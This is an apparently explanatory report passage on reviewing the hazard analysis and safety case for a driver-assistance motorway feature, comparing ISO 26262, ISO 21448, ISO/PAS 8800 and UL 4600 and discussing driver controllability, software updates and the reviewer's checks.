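- **"A driver who knows about a fault will guard against it."** Huang knew about this one. A warning in the handbook should not count as a reason to lower the risk rating.
- **"A driver will notice when the steering stops."** The 43 crashes within 5 seconds of an accidental cancellation are a reason to rate event (b) as C3, the worst controllability class, until a trial supports something better. They do not give the share of drivers who would fail.

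Given these changes, the monitor should add up glances away from the road over a longer period, and emergency braking should stay on whenever the assistant is active. The team could also limit the assistant to speeds from which the car reliably brakes for stationary vehicles.

Braking can reduce the risk of serious injury even when it doesn't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that braking just sufficient to avoid a collision at 62 mph would slow a car travelling at 74 mph to about 39 mph before impact. According to one study it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

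After changing the design, the team should recreate the original crash in tests that vary the speed, distance and lighting. Before release, it should also decide how to judge whether the change works on the road. In 2024, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Probe Intensifies*, NHTSA had to ask Tesla how far owners had driven since the recall update and how many hands-on-wheel warnings they had received. A manufacturer that records both before and after an update can compare warnings per kilometre, but it would still need gaze data to tell whether fewer warnings meant that drivers were paying more attention or had only learned to avoid the warnings.

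## Judging whether the analysis is adequate

Before the motorway assistant goes on sale, someone who did not carry out the hazard analysis should decide whether to believe it. This reviewer receives control diagrams, tables and test reports, but also needs the reasoning that connects them. Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application.

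According to Monkhouse, both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require a safety case but leave its format open. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with broad claims branching into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. The diagram makes unsupported claims easy to spot, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

### An argument pattern for shared control

Monkhouse's thesis includes a template in this notation, with blanks for the name of the feature. Its top goal, G1, is the claim that the feature avoids accidents caused by shared control. Three further goals support it.

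| Goal | Claim | Evidence for the motorway assistant | What to challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G2 | The analysis identifies all unsafe control actions and loss scenarios that arise from shared control | The responsibility table, the control diagram, entries A1 to D8, and the scenarios for events (a) and (b) | The word "all" |
| G3 | Safety requirements mitigate all of them | For D3, a requirement that the driver can tell in time whether the car has detected an obstacle | Whether meeting the requirement would change what drivers do |
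| G4 | Tests show that the feature behaves safely | Trials that reveal a stopped vehicle at various distances | Whether ordinary drivers took part |

Under G2, the analyst shows which driving tasks the automation performs and which other tasks, such as avoiding obstacles, keep the car safe at the same time. The analyst then lists the losses and hazards, applies the STPA guidewords, and looks for four kinds of loss scenario: faulty control or feedback, a correct command that the car does not carry out, a misjudged event, and a wrong or late choice of action. In event (a), for example, the automation misses a stopped vehicle, and the driver misjudges the event by expecting the car to brake.

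A reviewer can check that the analyst considered all four kinds for every unsafe control action, but nobody can confirm that the list is complete. The table with entries A1 to D8 had no empty cells, yet it lacked "steers out of the lane along the wrong line", an omission later revealed by the Mountain View crash.

G3 has three layers. Safety constraints address the hazards, requirements address the unsafe control actions, and the loss scenarios refine those requirements. For event (b), the silent loss of lane centring in a bend, the second layer might require a message when the system stops steering. The scenario in which sunlight washes out the dashboard symbol would then refine that requirement by adding a sound or a vibration.

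G4 calls for tests of each requirement and each loss scenario, and their results can conflict. Suppose the car is required to play a sound within 0.2 seconds of the steering stopping. It could pass that test 100 times out of 100 while most drivers still left the lane. A reviewer who receives only the results of requirement tests should treat G4 as unproven.

The pattern has gaps that the reviewer must cover separately. It supports claims only about a feature that is active and inside its operational design domain. Monkhouse notes that transfers into and out of that state carry their own risks, and event (b) is partly such a transfer. The pattern also has no goal for software updates. Its structure follows AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises for focusing on development. G1 sets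 no acceptable accident rate, so the manufacturer has to add one.

### Which standard answers which question

| Document | Question | Where it applies | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Can a malfunction make the car dangerous? | The camera fault in event (b) | How well a working system performs |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Is the car safe when nothing is broken? | Worn markings in event (b); the missed vehicle in event (a) | Faults, and deliberate abuse |
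| ISO/PAS 8800 | Is the AI component safe enough for its task? | The network and its training data in event (a) | Driver supervision as a subject in itself |
| UL 4600 | Is the whole safety argument complete and well supported? | A useful checklist for the machine's side | The driver's vigilance and ability to take over |

The first three overlap by design. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers hardware faults and systematic errors in AI elements as well as wrong outputs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to software that estimates a battery's charge, and explains that a function with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448. The motorway assistant therefore needs all three.

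UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), comes closest to a standard for the safety case itself, but it is meant for vehicles that drive without supervision. It covers whether the machine performs a change of control properly, but not whether the human can accept it. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

None of the four documents clearly covers how a driver's behaviour changes over time. An ISO 26262 rating does not account for changes as drivers gain experience. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, but trusting the car to brake is not clearly misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 is about the AI, and UL 4600 excludes driver vigilance.

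This gap also affects the target for the AI. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, but they have not been able to do this for Level 3 systems. At Level 2, the translation depends on how often drivers catch the network's misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manufacturer accepts one collision with a stopped vehicle per 100 million km. If drivers fail to catch 1 in 100 misses, the network may miss one vehicle per million km. If they fail to catch 1 in 5, it may miss only one per 20 million km. Without data on drivers, engineers cannot tell which target the network has to meet.

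Newer kinds of AI expose further gaps in the standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) built a safety argument for a vehicle containing a large language model and examined the hazard of delayed steering. At 108 km/h, a vehicle travels 15 metres during a half-second delay. The paper found the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

None of the four documents has had a new edition since December 2024, but three are under revision:

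- **ISO 26262:** the 2018 edition still applies. ISO is revising Part 3, which contains the risk rating, and has scheduled a 12-week ballot on a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* from 14 October 2026. Part 8 includes change management.
- **ISO 21448:** the 2022 edition still applies. ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026.
- **ISO/PAS 8800:** ISO marked the 2024 edition for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two proposed successor parts. Work on a technical report about applying it to automotive use cases began in June.

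The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, from 2023. A reviewer should check which editions the team used and not accept a draft in place of a published one.

### Whether "QM" components escape scrutiny

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers often exclude AI components rated QM, the class below ASIL A, from rigorous safety evaluation. Their example is a hands-off feature much like the motorway assistant. The perception software mistakes a road near a motorway for the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

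Under ISO 26262, they rated the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. They recorded the reason as "Not safety relevant since driver is responsible for ensuring safe ODD activation", where ODD means operational design domain. Their SOTIF analysis used the same severity and controllability classes but reached a different result, because ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk whenever both classes are above zero.

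The argument is sound, because a low rating for malfunctions does not measure the risk from a working network that misreads a road. But it corrects a misunderstanding more than a gap in the standards, since ISO 21448 already covers this case. The researchers, who all work at Qualcomm, do not measure how often companies make this mistake. They constructed the example and assumed, rather than calculated, that the remaining risk was too high.

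The QM rating itself looks doubtful. It depends on rating controllability as C2, since the researchers' table gives ASIL A with C3. The recorded reason for C2 mentions only the driver's duty, not the driver's ability. A driver whose car has just offered hands-off driving has some reason to think the road is suitable. Asking for the controllability data might have exposed the problem before anyone began a SOTIF analysis.

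Abbaspour and colleagues also derive requirements for the software, which they present as a proof of concept. These requirements show why a reviewer should check the content of requirements as well as their presence. One requires the software to classify whether the car is inside its domain with at least 99% accuracy, and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Elsewhere, the list specifies five readings per second, which is 180,000 in ten hours. If each reading counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows one. Another requirement makes the car slow to 10 km/h or less when its position estimate drifts too far. On a motorway, that could cause the rear-end collision in H3.

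They recommend a full SOTIF assessment for every AI perception component. A quick first step is to search the ratings for QM entries that give the driver as the reason.

### Questions for the reviewer

| Question | Sign of failure | A good answer for the motorway assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What data support each assumption about the driver? | "The driver will notice", with no trial cited | Response times from people who have used the assistant for weeks |
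| Which hazards arise when nothing is broken? | Every cause is a failed component | A working network that labels a stopped vehicle as road |
| What protects people if the driver does nothing? | "Driver intervenes" is the mitigation for nearly every hazard | A longer following distance, and emergency braking that does not rely on the same network |
| How will people misuse the feature? | A handbook warning closes the entry | Tests with repeated short glances, and with a phone held in line with the road |
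| Can one follow each hazard to a test result? | The trail stops at a requirement | H1, then D3, the driver's wait, the display requirement, and measured braking times |
| What has changed since the analysis? | The analysis names an older software version | A dated re-analysis for the version on sale |

Naming the driver as the mitigation for everything can also make the estimated chance of failure too low. Suppose an analysis of event (a) credits the driver three times, for watching the road, noticing that the car isn't braking, and pressing the brake. If the team gives each step a 1 in 10 chance of failure and multiplies these as if the steps were separate safeguards, it gets a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driver fails to stop the car. But the driver must do all three to stop the car, so if the failures are independent, the driver fails 27% of the time.

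A team's misuse analysis might omit the water bottle hung on the steering wheel because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse. UL 4600 includes reasonably foreseeable abuse, so the reviewer has grounds to ask the team to analyze this case.

Checking every trail from hazard to test may take too long, but a reviewer can check a random sample instead. If all 20 trails in a sample are intact, that supports only the claim that at least 86% of all trails are intact, as with the 20 drivers in a controllability trial. It also helps to start from a few tests and ask which hazard each one addresses.

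### Re-analysis after a software update

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a paper for the US Department of Transportation, distinguishes assurance during design from assurance during operation, when engineers look for hazards that the design work did not reveal. A software update requires both. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a modified AI system to be approved again before release. That approval concerns the AI, so the manufacturer still has to consider how the update affects the driver.

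Suppose an update raises the network's confidence threshold for braking. This should reduce A2, braking for objects that aren't there, but it may make A1, the failure to brake for a stopped vehicle, more common. Drivers who learned to trust the old version would get no sign of the change.

Even an update that only improves the car can make the old controllability trial outdated, because drivers may become less alert. For each update, the reviewer should therefore ask for a record of what changed, which unsafe control actions and driver expectations it affects, and which earlier test results still apply.

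Evidence from distance driven is especially hard to carry over to an updated network. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of one undesired event per million km. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets it, a manufacturer needs about 3 million km without such an event, if events occur independently at a constant rate. After an update, much of that distance is evidence about the old version. Engineers can run old recordings through the new network, but they can't learn from the recordings how drivers will respond to it.

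### Whether such reviews find real defects

There is little evidence that reviews of this kind find real defects. Monkhouse evaluated her shared-control method mostly through her own case studies. She describes the evaluation as "somewhat inconclusive" and acknowledges a bias towards showing where the method works. The workshop at Oxbotica was too short for the engineers to apply the method fully to their own system. She filled in the argument pattern for an automated lane-keeping system but had no test results to support G4.

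One engineer from outside the research, Oxbotica's principal validation engineer, reviewed the pattern. The engineer found it representative of how companies validate highly automated driving, but thought it artificial to separate shared-control requirements from other requirements. This review is evidence that the pattern is plausible, but not that it can expose a bad analysis.

Monkhouse noticed that the NHTSA lane-centring study leaves out a stability hazard. This is the nearest thing to a defect found by review, but she may have noticed the omission through experience rather than through her method. She explains that stronger evidence is scarce because analysts get little feedback unless an accident happens, and because repeating a large analysis with a second method costs too much.

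An easier experiment would test the reviewers. Researchers could remove some unsafe control actions from a finished analysis, break some of its traceability links to tests, and count how many of these planted defects each reviewer finds with and without the questions above. Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers find defects in practice.

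On a real project, two reviewers working separately can estimate how many defects they have missed. If one finds 12 defects and the other 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both overlook the same kind of defect, the true total is higher.

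This is a reason to choose at least one reviewer with a different background from outside the company. Monkhouse criticises her own desk studies for showing only how well a model works "in the hands of its inventor", and a design team reviewing its own analysis has the same problem. An independent assessor is less likely to share the team's assumptions and has less to lose by delaying a release, if the assessor's next contract does not depend on a favourable answer. But if the manufacturer has never measured how experienced drivers respond when the steering stops, even an independent assessor can only refuse to accept a claim about that response, and cannot determine whether it is true.
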